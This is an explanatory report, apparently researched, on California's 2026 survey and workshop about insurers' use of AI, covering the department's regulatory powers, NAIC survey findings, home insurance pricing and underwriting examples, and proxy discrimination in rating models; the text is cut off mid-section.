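# California's 2026 survey and workshop on insurers' use of artificial intelligence

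## The announcement and how California regulates insurance

On November 13, 2026, the California Department of Insurance, the state agency that licenses and supervises insurers, announced a survey on how insurance companies use artificial intelligence (AI) and a workshop to ask the public what safeguards the department should consider. Insurers' responses to the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey are due on December 30. The department plans to hold the workshop online on December 15 at 10 a.m.

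According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), the survey covers how insurers deploy AI, what governance structures they use to oversee it, what part third-party vendors play, and how adopting AI affects the insurers' operations. Governance here means a company's internal arrangements for approving a system, checking it and answering for its mistakes. Third-party vendors are outside companies that supply insurers with data, scores, models or software.

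The department has invited consumers, insurers, researchers, technology developers, academics, consumer advocates and anyone else interested to the workshop. Its topics are transparency, fairness, privacy, human oversight, accountability, and insurers' responsibility for technology supplied by vendors. The survey also has questions about vendors, and its questions about governance overlap with human oversight and accountability. Fairness and privacy are not among the survey's four headings, so it is unclear whether insurers will have to report, for example, how they test a model for bias, though a question about governance could well include it. People at the workshop will speak without having seen any survey results, while insurers will have another 15 days to finish their answers after hearing them.

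The department said the survey answers and the workshop would help it decide whether consumers need more safeguards, whether insurers need transparency standards, and whether it should issue regulatory guidance. *Effort focuses on safeguards for AI in insurance*, in the local newspaper Oakdale Leader, also lists supporting responsible innovation as an aim. The official headline, listed under November 13 in the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026), describes a statewide effort "to establish consumer safeguards for AI in insurance", which suggests that safeguards will follow. The department has proposed no rule, so its more cautious statement of purpose is the better guide.

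The press accounts do not give the wording of the questions or name the insurers that received them. It is therefore unclear which kinds of insurance the survey covers, how insurers are to define AI, and whether the department is using its legal power to demand answers.

The department has made similar inquiries before. It once sent a survey about automated decision tools to more than 50 property and casualty insurers (companies that cover homes, cars and liability), according to a note on the legal publishing site JD Supra. It also held an online workshop on insurers' algorithms with the aim of adopting rules, according to IIABCal, a trade association for insurance agents and brokers. In 2026 California joined a pilot run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate and draft model rules. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool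 Pilot Program to 12 States*, by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, says that from March to September 2026 regulators were to try out a common way of assessing an insurer's AI.

The NAIC's surveys partly explain the interest. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, the share of companies that reported using AI or planning to was highest in health insurance, at 92%, followed by auto (88%), home (70%) and life (58%). These figures include companies that only plan to use AI, so they overstate current use.

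### The commissioner and the department

Californians elect the insurance commissioner, who heads the department. Ricardo Lara holds the office until January 2027, when Jane Kim takes over. Insurance Journal's *People Moves* (2026) reported on December 4 that Kim had named a committee of transition advisers. The department regulates home, auto, life, health and workers' compensation insurance, among other kinds, according to CalMatters' *What California's insurance commissioner does* (2026). In a release on a package of consumer bills, the California Department of Insurance (2026) describes itself as the consumer protection agency for the country's largest insurance market.

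A few of its actions in 2026 show what that involves. In May the department announced legal action against State Farm, a large home and auto insurer, after an investigation that it said had found widespread mishandling of claims from the Los Angeles wildfires. In September Lara proposed that auto insurers stop using marital status to set rates. On November 10, three days before the AI announcement, the department said it was protecting 50,000 people in three counties from losing their policies at renewal after a wildfire emergency. None of these actions depended on whether an insurer had used a computer model. The department has authority over what an insurer does to its customers, and it still supervises the insurer when the insurer hands a task to software.

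The department also checks that insurers will have the money to pay future claims. In a June release, the California Department of Insurance (2026) compares this confidential oversight to the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. In the same release, Lara said that a new regulation on long-term solvency drew on lessons about the challenges from AI and climate change. The present survey is mostly about how insurers treat people, although a badly built pricing model can also hurt the insurer if it sets prices too low for the risk.

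The department regulates prices most tightly. Under Proposition 103, which California voters approved in 1988, insurers need the state's approval before they change their property and casualty rates. This rule, known as prior approval, applies to home and auto insurance but not to life, health or workers' compensation. An insurer that wants to raise its home rates must file an application with supporting data, and the public can look up rate filings in an online viewing room. The department links to this room from *California sets global standard for insurance resilience* and the rest of its website. An insurer doesn't need approval before it installs software to sort claims or answer customers. To learn about those uses, the department depends much more on complaints, inspections and asking insurers directly, so a survey can add useful information.

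California divides the regulation of health coverage between two agencies. The Department of Managed Health Care, which does not report to the insurance commissioner, regulates most managed care plans, including health maintenance organizations, which generally pay only for care within their own network of doctors and hospitals. The Department of Insurance supervises health policies that insurers sell under the state's Insurance Code. Federal law governs Medicare and largely governs the plans that big employers pay for out of their own funds. The survey results will therefore omit most of the state's managed care plans, even if every health insurer under the commissioner's authority answers in full.

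### One home policy, from application to claim

Suppose a couple buys a house in the Sierra Nevada foothills and applies for home insurance. The company first decides whether to insure them and on what terms, which is called underwriting. The underwriter will want to know the age of the roof, how close brush grows to the walls, and what claims the couple has made before. Some of this information comes from the application, and much of the rest can come from vendors that sell claims histories, aerial photographs and wildfire risk scores. The company may then accept the couple, turn them down, or accept them on conditions, such as a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) or the removal of a tree. At this stage, the company can use AI image software to grade the roof from a photograph, or an AI model to combine the information about the house and the couple into a single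 score.

Next comes rating, the calculation of the premium from facts about the customer or the property. In a common design the insurer starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each relevant fact:

premium = base rate × roof factor × location factor

In an invented example, a base rate of $1,200 is multiplied by 0.90 for a fire-resistant roof and 1.25 for the location, giving a premium of $1,350. If a vendor's score wrongly placed the house in a riskier class with a location factor of 1.50, the premium would be $1,620. Real rating plans have many more factors, but an error in one affects the premium in the same way.

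The location factor may rest on a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of many possible fires or storms and the damage each would do. The department held an earlier workshop on allowing such models in rate-making. United Policyholders' *California insurance workshop addresses legal, transparency issues*, a page on a consumer group's website, describes 30 presenters and a discussion of how to use the models while meeting Proposition 103's requirements for public inspection. This was difficult because vendors regard the workings of their models as trade secrets. The same problem will come up at the December 15 workshop.

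An insurer can use the same number for underwriting and rating. For example, it might charge the couple more as the wildfire score rises and refuse to insure their house past some cutoff. The law treats these decisions differently because prior approval is a control on rates. When the policy comes up for renewal each year, the insurer can also reassess the house, perhaps with a newer photograph, and decline to renew. The department restricted such nonrenewals in the three counties in November.

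In the third year a pipe bursts, and the couple reports the damage. In claims handling, the insurer investigates the loss, values it, and pays or denies the claim. An adjuster investigates what happened and whether the policy covers it. A sudden burst usually qualifies, while a slow leak that the owners ignored often does not. If the repair costs $18,000 and the deductible is $2,500, the insurer owes $15,500. Software can route simple claims to fast payment, estimate the damage from photographs, flag possible fraud or draft the letter that explains a denial. A mistake in claims handling generally costs the customer more than a mistake in rating, since the whole value of the claim is at stake and the family may be living in a hotel.

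Health insurers use utilization review to check whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered, often before the patient receives it. Home insurance has no close counterpart to this step.

California law forbids discrimination in rate-making, in accepting applications, in handling claims, and in cancelling or declining to renew policies, according to a passage that IIABCal quotes about the earlier workshop on algorithms. In insurance, unfair discrimination means treating people differently without a legally accepted reason, such as a difference in risk. The law therefore lets insurers charge more for a house that is more likely to burn.

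### Statistical models, machine learning and generative AI

Insurers were calculating with data long before anyone in the business spoke of AI, and the word now covers tools that have little in common. The conventional tool for rating is the generalized linear model, a statistical formula whose shape an analyst chooses in advance. The analyst decides which facts go in, and a computer then estimates from past claims how much weight each should carry. A typical version is

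log(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the house and each b is its estimated weight. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, which is how insurers arrive at factors to multiply: a weight of 0.223 on the location becomes a factor of about 1.25. A regulator can read such a model line by line and ask the company to justify any single factor.

In machine learning, the data determine more of the form of the model. In one popular method, gradient boosting, a program builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. Such a model may capture that an old roof matters far more when brush grows close to the house, even if no analyst thought to include that combination. It may therefore predict losses better, but it is also harder to explain, because no single line in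 it contains the effect of the roof. The boundary with conventional statistics is blurred, however. In both, a computer fits weights to past data, and many textbooks present the linear model as the simplest kind of machine learning.

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the likely options. An insurer might use one to summarize a 300-page claim file, draft letters or talk to customers. The system may write two different summaries of the same file, and either may contain a fluent but false statement.

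That makes such systems awkward to check with insurers' existing methods. A company can test a pricing model by comparing its predictions with the losses that followed, but there is often no single right answer to compare a summary with. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on exploratory research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for the people who calculate insurance risks. The researchers found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models, which give the same output whenever the input is the same, are straining under generative AI. Most machine learning models for pricing are also deterministic once trained. Even when they are hard to explain, they can be easy to rerun, which helps an examiner who wants to reconstruct a decision a year later.

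Regulators and scholars group these technologies differently. In the earlier survey, the department asked about automated decision tools, including big data, AI and machine learning. Cole, Fier and Marzen's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026) and the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* both treat AI and machine learning as one category. However, the NAIC also supplied separate lists of definitions for areas such as marketing, risk management and model governance.

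The choice of definition affects what a rule covers and how insurers answer the survey. A rule that covers only machine learning could miss a conventional model that relies on the same questionable fact about a customer. One that covers only automated decisions could miss a chatbot's summary even when it is all a human adjuster reads before denying a claim. In the survey, an insurer that prices homes with a generalized linear model could truthfully report no AI in its rating under a narrow definition, but under a broad one it would have to report that AI sets every premium it charges.

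## How the survey gathers information and what earlier surveys found

An insurance regulator can ask companies for information, order them to supply it, or send examiners to look for it. Asking takes little time or money, but companies can decline or choose what to mention. Examiners can compare a company's answers with its files, but they examine only one company or corporate group at a time.

### Requests, data calls and examinations

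After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the department asked home insurers to pay survivors up to 100% of their coverage limit for personal belongings without a detailed inventory of what had burned. The law required only 30%. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California Update to Request of Insurers to Pay Wildfire Survivors* (2025), the department asked insurers to state in writing whether they would comply, and then released the responses. A majority agreed to pay at least 75%. The department could not legally require the others to pay that much, but releasing the responses let customers see which insurers they were.

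In a data call, a regulator orders many insurers to report the same facts in the same form. The California Department of Insurance's *Survey of Marketing System Information* (2026), for instance, required every licensed property and casualty insurer to report by June 30 how it sells its policies. Some data calls apply only to insurers above a certain size. The department's *2026 CAIDS Instructions Guide* (2026), for a survey on diversity in insurance companies, sets the threshold at $75 million in California premiums. The department told insurers that the deadline for that survey comes from section 927 and the following sections of the Insurance Code.

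A newer data call covers catastrophe models, a technology close to AI. Since 2026, California Legislative Information's *California Insurance Code* has required property insurers in groups with at least $50 million in the relevant premiums to report each year on their use of these models and on their reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). Each company's report is confidential, but the commissioner must publish combined figures that identify no one. An insurer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for every 30 days. If the failure is willful, the penalty is up to $10,000 for every 30 days, with a total limit of $100,000.

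Examinations can give the commissioner more detailed information. Section 730 of the *California Insurance Code* requires the commissioner to examine every insurer admitted to the California market at least once every five years, and allows more frequent examinations. Some examinations cover an insurer's finances, and market conduct examinations cover how it treats its customers. Insurers must give examiners free access to their books, documents and computer records, and the commissioner can question people under oath. If an examination requires it, the commissioner may also investigate other businesses, which could include the vendor that built an insurer's model. The insurer ordinarily pays for the examination, including any actuaries or other specialists the commissioner brings in.

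An examination is a slow way to learn about an industry. Once it ends, the examiner has up to 60 days to file a report and the company has 30 days to respond. The commissioner then has another 30 days to adopt the report, reject it or send the examiners back for more information. By comparison, the deadline for answering the AI survey is only 47 days after the survey's announcement.

An insurer's answers about AI could also lead to an examination, even if the department never writes a new rule. Under section 730, the commissioner must consider "data derived from industry surveys or interrogatories", among other things, when deciding whom to examine and how thoroughly.

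The same section allows the commissioner to postpone a market conduct examination for up to three years. The insurer's last examination must have produced no significant negative findings, its complaint rate must be in the lowest quarter for its line of business, and the department's market analysis must have found no other significant concern. Complaints are a weak guide to problems with AI, because customers who don't know that software graded their roof have no reason to complain about the software. The AI survey could alert the department to such a use before anyone complains, which would give it a reason not to postpone the examination.

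The commissioner can also demand evidence outside an examination. Section 12924 of the *California Insurance Code* lets the commissioner subpoena testimony and documents "on any subject touching insurance business". If a witness ignores a subpoena, the commissioner can ask a court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

### Whether insurers must answer, and who may see the answers

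It is unclear whether the department has required insurers to answer the AI survey, though it has the power to do so through a subpoena or an examination. Insurance Journal reported only that the department "is seeking information" and gave a due date, which would fit either a request or an order.

Whether the survey is voluntary or compulsory would affect the results. If it is voluntary, an insurer with a well-run AI program has more reason to reply than one that has never counted its models, so the totals will probably make the industry look better organized than it is. If it is compulsory, the department can at least pursue insurers that don't reply. The department could also combine the two approaches, as it already does on climate.

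The California Department of Insurance's *Climate Risk Disclosure Survey* (2026) is compulsory for insurers licensed in the state that collected more than $100 million in premiums nationwide in 2025. California runs the survey with 28 other states and US jurisdictions, and an insurer required to respond to one of them need not respond separately to California. For the previous year, more than 1,800 companies responded, representing over 86% of the US insurance market. There were fewer distinct responses than companies, because companies in the same group may submit the same answers if their practices are the same.

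Insurers write their main climate response as a narrative, which the department posts on its website. The department also asks them to consider answering a set of voluntary yes-or-no questions. The narratives let companies explain themselves, but 1,800 of them are hard to compare, and insurers can skip the yes-or-no questions, which would be easy to tabulate. A survey on AI faces the same problem. The department would learn very little from a "yes" beside "human oversight" without a description of what the human does.

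The legal protection for an insurer's AI answers depends on which power the department is using. If the survey is part of an examination, section 735.5 makes the information confidential and protects it from subpoena. The commissioner may still share examination findings and market analysis data with other insurance regulators, law enforcement and the NAIC if the recipients agree in writing to keep the material confidential. The commissioner may also make material public to further a "legal or regulatory action". The law on examinations does not define that phrase, so insurers cannot be certain whether it covers writing a new regulation.

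Outside an examination, insurers would rely more on section 12919, which treats communications to the commissioner about a licensed company as made "in official confidence". California's Evidence Code gives public agencies a privilege to withhold such information, generally after weighing the need for secrecy against the need for disclosure. Because the privilege belongs to the agency, it helps the department resist an outsider's demand for the answers but probably does little to stop the department from publishing them, as it did with the wildfire responses in 2025. Under section 12921.2, the public may also inspect any department record that the state's public records law does not exempt.

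The Legislature avoided most of this uncertainty for the reports on reinsurance and catastrophe models by exempting them from the public records law. Press accounts mention no such exemption for the AI survey, so the terms the department sent insurers with the questions are important. Insurers may answer more frankly about failed projects or weak controls if the department promised confidentiality. If it plans to publish each company's answers, consumer groups can compare them with what the company does, but the company's lawyers will draft the answers with those readers in mind.

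### California's earlier survey of automated decision tools

The law firm Locke Lord described the department's previous survey, of more than 50 property and casualty insurers, in an undated note on JD Supra. According to the note, the department promised to keep individual responses confidential but said it might later publish combined results with the companies' identities removed. Locke Lord merged with another firm at the start of 2025, so the department must have sent the survey in 2024 or earlier.

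The survey's questions covered rating, underwriting, claims handling, fraud detection, marketing and loss prevention (helping customers avoid damage). They asked about big data as well as AI, so an insurer could not omit a tool just because it classified the tool as statistics.

The earlier survey also sought information that might help the department develop guidance or a regulatory framework. Locke Lord noted that combined results could eventually appear in a Statement of Reasons, the document in which a California agency explains why it is proposing a regulation. The department could use the 2026 answers in the same way.

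The department does not appear to have published any results from the earlier survey, so researchers and consumer groups have no California baseline for judging the new answers. If the department repeats some of the questions, it can compare old and new answers itself, at least for the companies it surveyed before.

### What the NAIC found in four kinds of insurance

The best public figures come from the NAIC. Its *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the NAIC set up a working group on big data and AI in 2019, and that the group began surveying insurers in 2021, one line of business at a time. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results*, a presentation by Vermont's insurance commissioner (Gaffney, 2023), dates the auto report to December 2022, the home report to August 2023 and the life report to December 2023. The health report followed in May 2025.

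The participating states ran the auto and health surveys under their market conduct examination powers, which gave them legal authority to require answers and to keep each company's reply confidential. The NAIC released the combined results. California could run its own survey in the same way.

Nine states took part in the auto survey: Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. Vermont joined them for the home survey, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2023 National Meeting Highlights*. The health survey had 16 states, including Colorado, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia. California did not take part in any of the three. Many large insurers operate both in California and in the participating states, so the national figures surely include some of the same companies, but they cannot show what those companies do with California customers.

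The table shows the percentage of responding insurers that were using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it, which is the only measure all four surveys share. It also shows which surveys counted generalized linear models, the conventional tool for pricing, as AI.

| Insurance | Report | States | Insurers surveyed | Generalized linear models counted as AI? | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI |
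|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 9 | 193 responded; over $75 million in 2020 auto premiums | No | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 10 | 194 received the survey | No | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 14 | 161 responded; over $250 million in 2021 premiums, term insurance on more than 10,000 lives, or selected technology startups | Yes | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 16 | 93 responded; over $250 million in 2023 premiums, or a significant market share | Yes | 92% |

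Reports of survey results can blur the difference between using AI and planning to look into it. According to the headline of an article by Hilton (2023), in *NAIC survey*, 88% of insurers "are using" AI or machine learning, although the article's first sentence gave the full definition. Fenwick likewise calls the NAIC's percentages adoption rates. The headline was more careful when Hilton (2023) reported the home survey six months later, giving 70% as the share of insurers that are using AI "or are interested" in it.

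The NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of the 93 insurers in the health survey, or about 78, were already using AI or machine learning. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memorandum to an NAIC committee, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), counted 86 companies that were using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it. About eight companies therefore had plans but were not yet using AI. The remaining seven had no plans, and their most common explanation was that they saw no compelling business reason.

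The two measures can't be compared with each other. On the same question, health insurers were ahead of auto insurers, 92% to 88%. The health insurers' 84% comes from the other measure, so comparing it with the auto insurers' 88% would wrongly suggest that health insurers lagged.

Of the 193 auto insurers that responded, 135 (70%) said they used AI in claims. Some of the others may have used it elsewhere, such as in marketing, so current use across the business was between 70% and 88%. Hilton reports that 96 companies used claims models to give adjusters information, 58 to help decide who should handle a claim, 55 to evaluate images of the damage, and 50 to help determine the settlement amount. Only nine companies used AI to approve claims, and none said they used it to deny them.

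The gap between interest and use was widest in health insurance pricing. For individual health plans, 17 insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it to estimate trends in costs and the use of care, but Humphreys found that no insurer had put a model into production to calculate such rating factors. By contrast, more than half of the companies had AI in production for risk adjustment, which compensates health plans for covering sicker people, and more than half had it for sales and marketing. In prior authorization, the part of utilization review that takes place before treatment, 52 insurers with individual plans reported AI for approvals and nine for denials.

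Life insurers were the least interested in AI. *NAIC survey reveals continued growth of AI*, by the accounting and advisory firm Baker Tilly, lists their main uses as marketing (36%) and underwriting (34%), ahead of pricing (18%) and risk management (11%). Their total was low even though the life survey counted generalized linear models as AI, which should have raised it. The auto and home surveys excluded these models, so with a common definition the gap between auto and life insurers would probably be wider than the 30 points in the table.

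The health survey also used the broader definition, but this may have made less difference there. Humphreys reports that 68 insurers with individual plans relied on generalized linear models for less than a quarter of their business. The most common techniques that insurers named were ensembles, which combine many models into one prediction, as gradient boosting does.

The auto and health reports were also more than two years apart, and in that time chatbots became ordinary office tools. Humphreys acknowledged that the delay was skewing the comparison, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*. The figures cannot show how far health insurers were ahead of auto insurers in any one year.

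More recent evidence is less complete. In May 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) described a survey by AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength. Live use of AI was most evident in areas such as information technology and software developer productivity. The main obstacles respondents named were data readiness (45%), security and privacy (43%), and the difficulty of connecting AI to older systems (41%). AM Best asked different questions of a different group, so its figures do not extend the NAIC's series. They are still a reason not to take "92% of health insurers" to mean that AI makes most decisions about customers.

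The NAIC's surveys also give some idea of how long California's might take. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulators pursue more data on industry use of AI* reports that the home survey went to 194 insurers, with responses due December 15, 2022, and that regulators were still waiting for eight of them in late March 2023. The report appeared in August, about eight months after the due date. The health survey took less time. Insurers could respond until January 2025, and the report appeared in May. If California's department takes about as long, any published results would come well into 2027, under Jane Kim.

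### What insurers' own answers can miss

The department can misjudge how much AI is in use even when insurers answer every question honestly. One cause is that definitions of AI vary, and the NAIC changed its own from one survey to the next. The department could reduce this problem by asking about each type of model separately, so that readers could choose whether to count generalized linear models as AI.

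Employees can report only the tools they know about. Humphreys found that insurers had developed 10% of their health models entirely on their own, 55% internally with components from other companies, and 13% jointly with a third party. They had obtained another 15% from a third party. These figures cover only the models that insurers recognized and listed, so the companies with the poorest records may report the least AI. For example, if a claims department subscribes to a program for reading repair estimates and the vendor adds a language model in a routine update, the survey response will omit it unless someone at the insurer notices and records the change.

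The number of companies using AI is also a poor measure of how many people it affects. Imagine ten home insurers, one with 5 million policies and nine with 50,000 each. If only the largest uses AI in claims, 10% of the insurers use it, but that one company holds 92% of the policies. The NAIC's size thresholds exclude the smallest companies from its figures, which reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. It would help to know how many applications, renewals or claims each system handled in a year.

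The word "use" can also hide a system's influence. No auto insurer reported that AI denied claims, but half of them gave adjusters information from AI models. An adjuster who denies a claim after reading that it looks suspicious has formally made the decision. A simple question about automated denials would not show how often adjusters depart from the model's suggestions, which would be much better evidence of the model's influence.

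Questions about safeguards have a similar weakness. The general ones are less informative than the specific ones, because agreeing with a principle is easier than setting up a procedure. Nearly 92% of the health insurers said they had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's, but the percentages were lower for particular practices in each part of the business. Only 57% to 63%, depending on the area, reported practices for telling consumers what data the insurer used and how to appeal or seek a remedy if the data was wrong.

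In the health survey, 63 insurers said they tested their algorithms' outcomes for bias and 21 said they did not. The summary describes the insurers' testing methods but does not report how many tests found bias or what the companies did about it. These answers therefore do not show how well the procedures work. An insurer that corrected a serious problem and one that did nothing with its results could both answer yes.

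None of the NAIC's headline percentages measures harm. To estimate harm, the department would need figures such as the number of denials that insurers later reversed, the size of any overcharges, and whether errors fell more heavily on some groups of customers. It already has part of this, because section 12921.4 of the Insurance Code requires the commissioner to look for patterns in complaints by insurer, area, line of insurance and type of violation. The department could compare those patterns with the survey answers to see, for example, whether complaints about claims rose after an insurer introduced a new system. Examiners could use such a rise to decide where to look, though it would not prove that the system was at fault, since a bad wildfire season could have the same effect.

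To check an insurer's survey answers, examiners would need its list of models, its test results and a sample of its decisions. If an insurer reports that a person reviews every denial, for example, an examiner can pull 50 denied claims and check how long each review took and whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the software. The NAIC pilot that California joined in 2026, which Lawson and colleagues describe, tested a common set of questions for this kind of inquiry. The set is now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

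## Pricing, underwriting and tests for unfair bias

An examiner checking a pricing or underwriting model has to know how it turns facts about a customer into a premium or a refusal, and where that process can disadvantage one group of customers. California has tightly controlled home and auto rates since 1988, but it has not prescribed a statistical test for racial bias.

### From past claims to a premium

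To build a pricing model, an insurer starts with several years of its own policies and claims. Each record covers one house over one period and includes what the company knew about it and any claims that followed. A house insured for six months counts as half a year of data. Analysts adjust old claims to today's building costs and estimate what unsettled claims will eventually cost. They usually remove claims from wildfires and other catastrophes and add a separate charge for them, because a few quiet years or one terrible year would distort the average. California finalized regulations in December 2024 that let insurers use catastrophe models in setting rates. According to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026), the state tied this permission to commitments to expand coverage in areas hit hard by wildfire.

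Insurers commonly predict how often claims will occur and how much each will cost with separate formulas, and then multiply the results:

expected loss = claim frequency × average cost per claim

The formulas for the number of claims and the cost per claim are often generalized linear models, so each fact about the house gets a factor in both. If houses in one location have 25% more claims than average and the claims cost the same, the location's combined factor is 1.25. If the claims there also cost 10% more, the combined factor is 1.25 × 1.10, or about 1.38.

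Consider again the couple in the Sierra Nevada foothills with a premium of $1,350. Suppose the model predicts 0.05 claims a year for their house, or one every 20 years, at an average cost of $16,200. The expected loss is $810 a year. The insurer also has $135 in fixed costs per policy, and it needs 30% of the premium for commissions, taxes, profit and other costs that rise with the price:

premium = ($810 + $135) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $1,350

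Before using the model, analysts test it on data they didn't use to fit it. They commonly sort the policies into ten bands by predicted loss and compare each band's prediction with its actual claims. This can reveal a model that is wrong overall, but it is a poor test for bias because overestimates of one group's losses and underestimates of another's can cancel out within each band.

An insurer can use machine learning to make its pricing more accurate without setting prices with it directly. Analysts can use gradient boosting to find an important combination, such as an old roof and nearby brush, and then add a factor for it to a conventional rating plan. The plan stays readable, although analysts chose the factor using a model that is much harder to read.

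### From a photograph to an underwriting decision

Roof scoring is a typical underwriting use of AI. A vendor photographs a region from aircraft, matches each building to an address, and uses software to outline the roof. A neural network, a machine learning model often used for images, then estimates the roof's material and marks signs of wear, such as missing shingles or rust. Developers train the network on photographs that people have labeled. The vendor may also fit the results to past claims, so that the score reflects the chance of a loss as well as the roof's appearance.

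The insurer decides how to use the score. On a scale of 0 to 100, it might accept houses that score 70 or more, send an inspector to those that score 40 to 69, and decline the rest. A small error near a cutoff can therefore change the decision. If a shadow lowered a house's score from 41 to 39, the insurer would decline it without an inspection. In a pricing model, the same error might add a few dollars to the premium.

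Even an accurate model can flag many sound roofs. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 roofs are in bad condition. The model catches 800 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 sound ones, which is 450. It has classified 93.5% of the roofs correctly, yet 36% of the roofs it flags are sound. If the insurer inspects every flagged house, it makes 450 unnecessary inspections. If it automatically declines to insure them, 450 households with sound roofs have to look for another insurer. An examiner should therefore ask how many flagged roofs turned out to be sound, because the overall accuracy doesn't show this.

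The errors may also be more common in some neighborhoods than in others. A network trained mostly on suburban shingle roofs may misread flat roofs in an older city neighborhood, though better training photographs could fix that. Accurate scores pose a harder problem, because homeowners with little money may put off replacing a roof, and insurers may then decline more of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the law and on what one thinks insurance is for.

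### What Proposition 103 already limits

Under Proposition 103, the commissioner must not approve a home or auto rate that is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The department's staff review insurers' filings, and members of the public can intervene and seek compensation for their costs.

In October 2026, Lara added a voluntary review before the formal filing. The department can publish its initial estimate of a justified range of rates, and an insurer can accept a lower figure or send more information. Insurance Journal reports that the department wants to reduce delays caused by incomplete applications and that the regulation keeps the process for public intervention. Writing for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Balber (2026) argues in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* that the rules would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings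 for policyholders. Outside experts who intervene can question a model's assumptions, which matters more as models become harder to interpret.

For auto insurance, Proposition 103 also ranks the factors that determine a premium. The driver's safety record must count most, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. The commissioner can approve optional factors related to the risk of loss, but these must count for less. In a machine learning model, the make of the car and the neighborhood together might predict claims better than mileage does. The insurer still could not give them more weight than mileage, because they are optional factors and mileage is mandatory.

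Marital status has been an optional factor in California auto rates since 1996, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Lara proposed removing it, arguing that rates should depend on how people drive and not on personal circumstances. Because the factor had to be related to the risk of loss to be approved, the proposal is partly a judgment about which predictors are fair. The same judgment could apply to facts an AI model uses.

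Proposition 103 limits auto underwriting too. Insurers must offer a policy, at a discount of at least 20%, to anyone who meets the legal definition of a good driver. Homeowners with a low roof score have no similar guarantee, and home insurance has no ranking of factors.

The prior approval rules do not cover life, health, workers' compensation, disability or title insurance. Health insurers file many of their rates for review, but the department cannot block a rate simply because it finds the increase unreasonable. A life insurer can start using a new mortality model without getting its rates approved, although laws against unfair discrimination still apply.

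Even for home and auto insurance, a rate filing is an incomplete check for racial bias. It can show that its rating factors match past losses, but ordinarily not what people of different races pay, because insurers do not ask customers for their race.

### Bulletin 2022-5

The department addressed racial bias directly in Bulletin 2022-5, released on June 30, 2022. The law firm Debevoise (2022) reports that the department was aware of recent allegations of discrimination in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims, and reminded companies to treat similarly situated people alike. In the department's announcement (California Department of Insurance, 2022), Lara said that insurers' growing use of consumer data could worsen inequities or raise prices "either deliberately or inadvertently".

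Some of the practices that prompted the bulletin involved claims, such as giving special scrutiny to claims from inner-city ZIP codes. Others involved using biometric and personal information unrelated to risk in marketing and underwriting. Carlton Fields' *California Throws Shade at Insurance Industry's Use of Big Data and Algorithms* adds that the department regarded geographic and homeownership data as suspect. But location is also an ordinary part of home insurance because fire risk varies from place to place, so whether it is a legitimate factor depends on what the model uses it to predict.

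The department was also concerned about apparently neutral characteristics that act as proxies for prohibited ones. It mentioned disparate impact too, which occurs when the same rule harms one group more than others. Insurers must conduct "their own due diligence" to make sure a rating, underwriting or marketing tool complies with the law before they use it, according to McDermott's *Insurance Regulators Examine Private Passenger Auto Insurance*. They must also give people specific reasons for adverse underwriting decisions.

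The bulletin explains how the department reads existing law but contains no statistical test or threshold. Insurers could therefore describe very different practices as due diligence, such as comparing outcomes by estimated race every quarter or asking a vendor for a written assurance.

Consumer advocates doubt that the department needs new law to act. Harvey Rosenfield, who founded Consumer Watchdog and wrote Proposition 103, argued at a department workshop on bias in September 2022 that insurers' use of algorithms to discriminate unfairly already violates California law (Rosenfield 2022, *Comments of Harvey Rosenfield*).

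### How a model can discriminate without knowing the group

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a protected group through a permitted variable that correlates with membership in that group. The most widely used mathematical account comes from the actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman and colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, sets out three ways to calculate a price before expenses. In their notation, Y is the cost of a customer's claims, X is the facts an insurer may use, and D is the protected characteristic.

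The best-estimate price is the expected cost given everything, including the protected characteristic:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

It is the most accurate price, but it discriminates directly. The obvious remedy is to leave D out, which gives what the researchers call the unawareness price:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X)

The sum runs over every group d. The last term, P(d | X), is the probability that a customer with those permitted facts belongs to group d. The model's price therefore depends on the customer's likely group membership, even though nobody supplied that information or designed the model to infer it.

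To remove the guess, Lindholm and colleagues replace that probability with a fixed mix of groups, P*(d), which is the same for every customer:

μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d)

They call the result the discrimination-free price.

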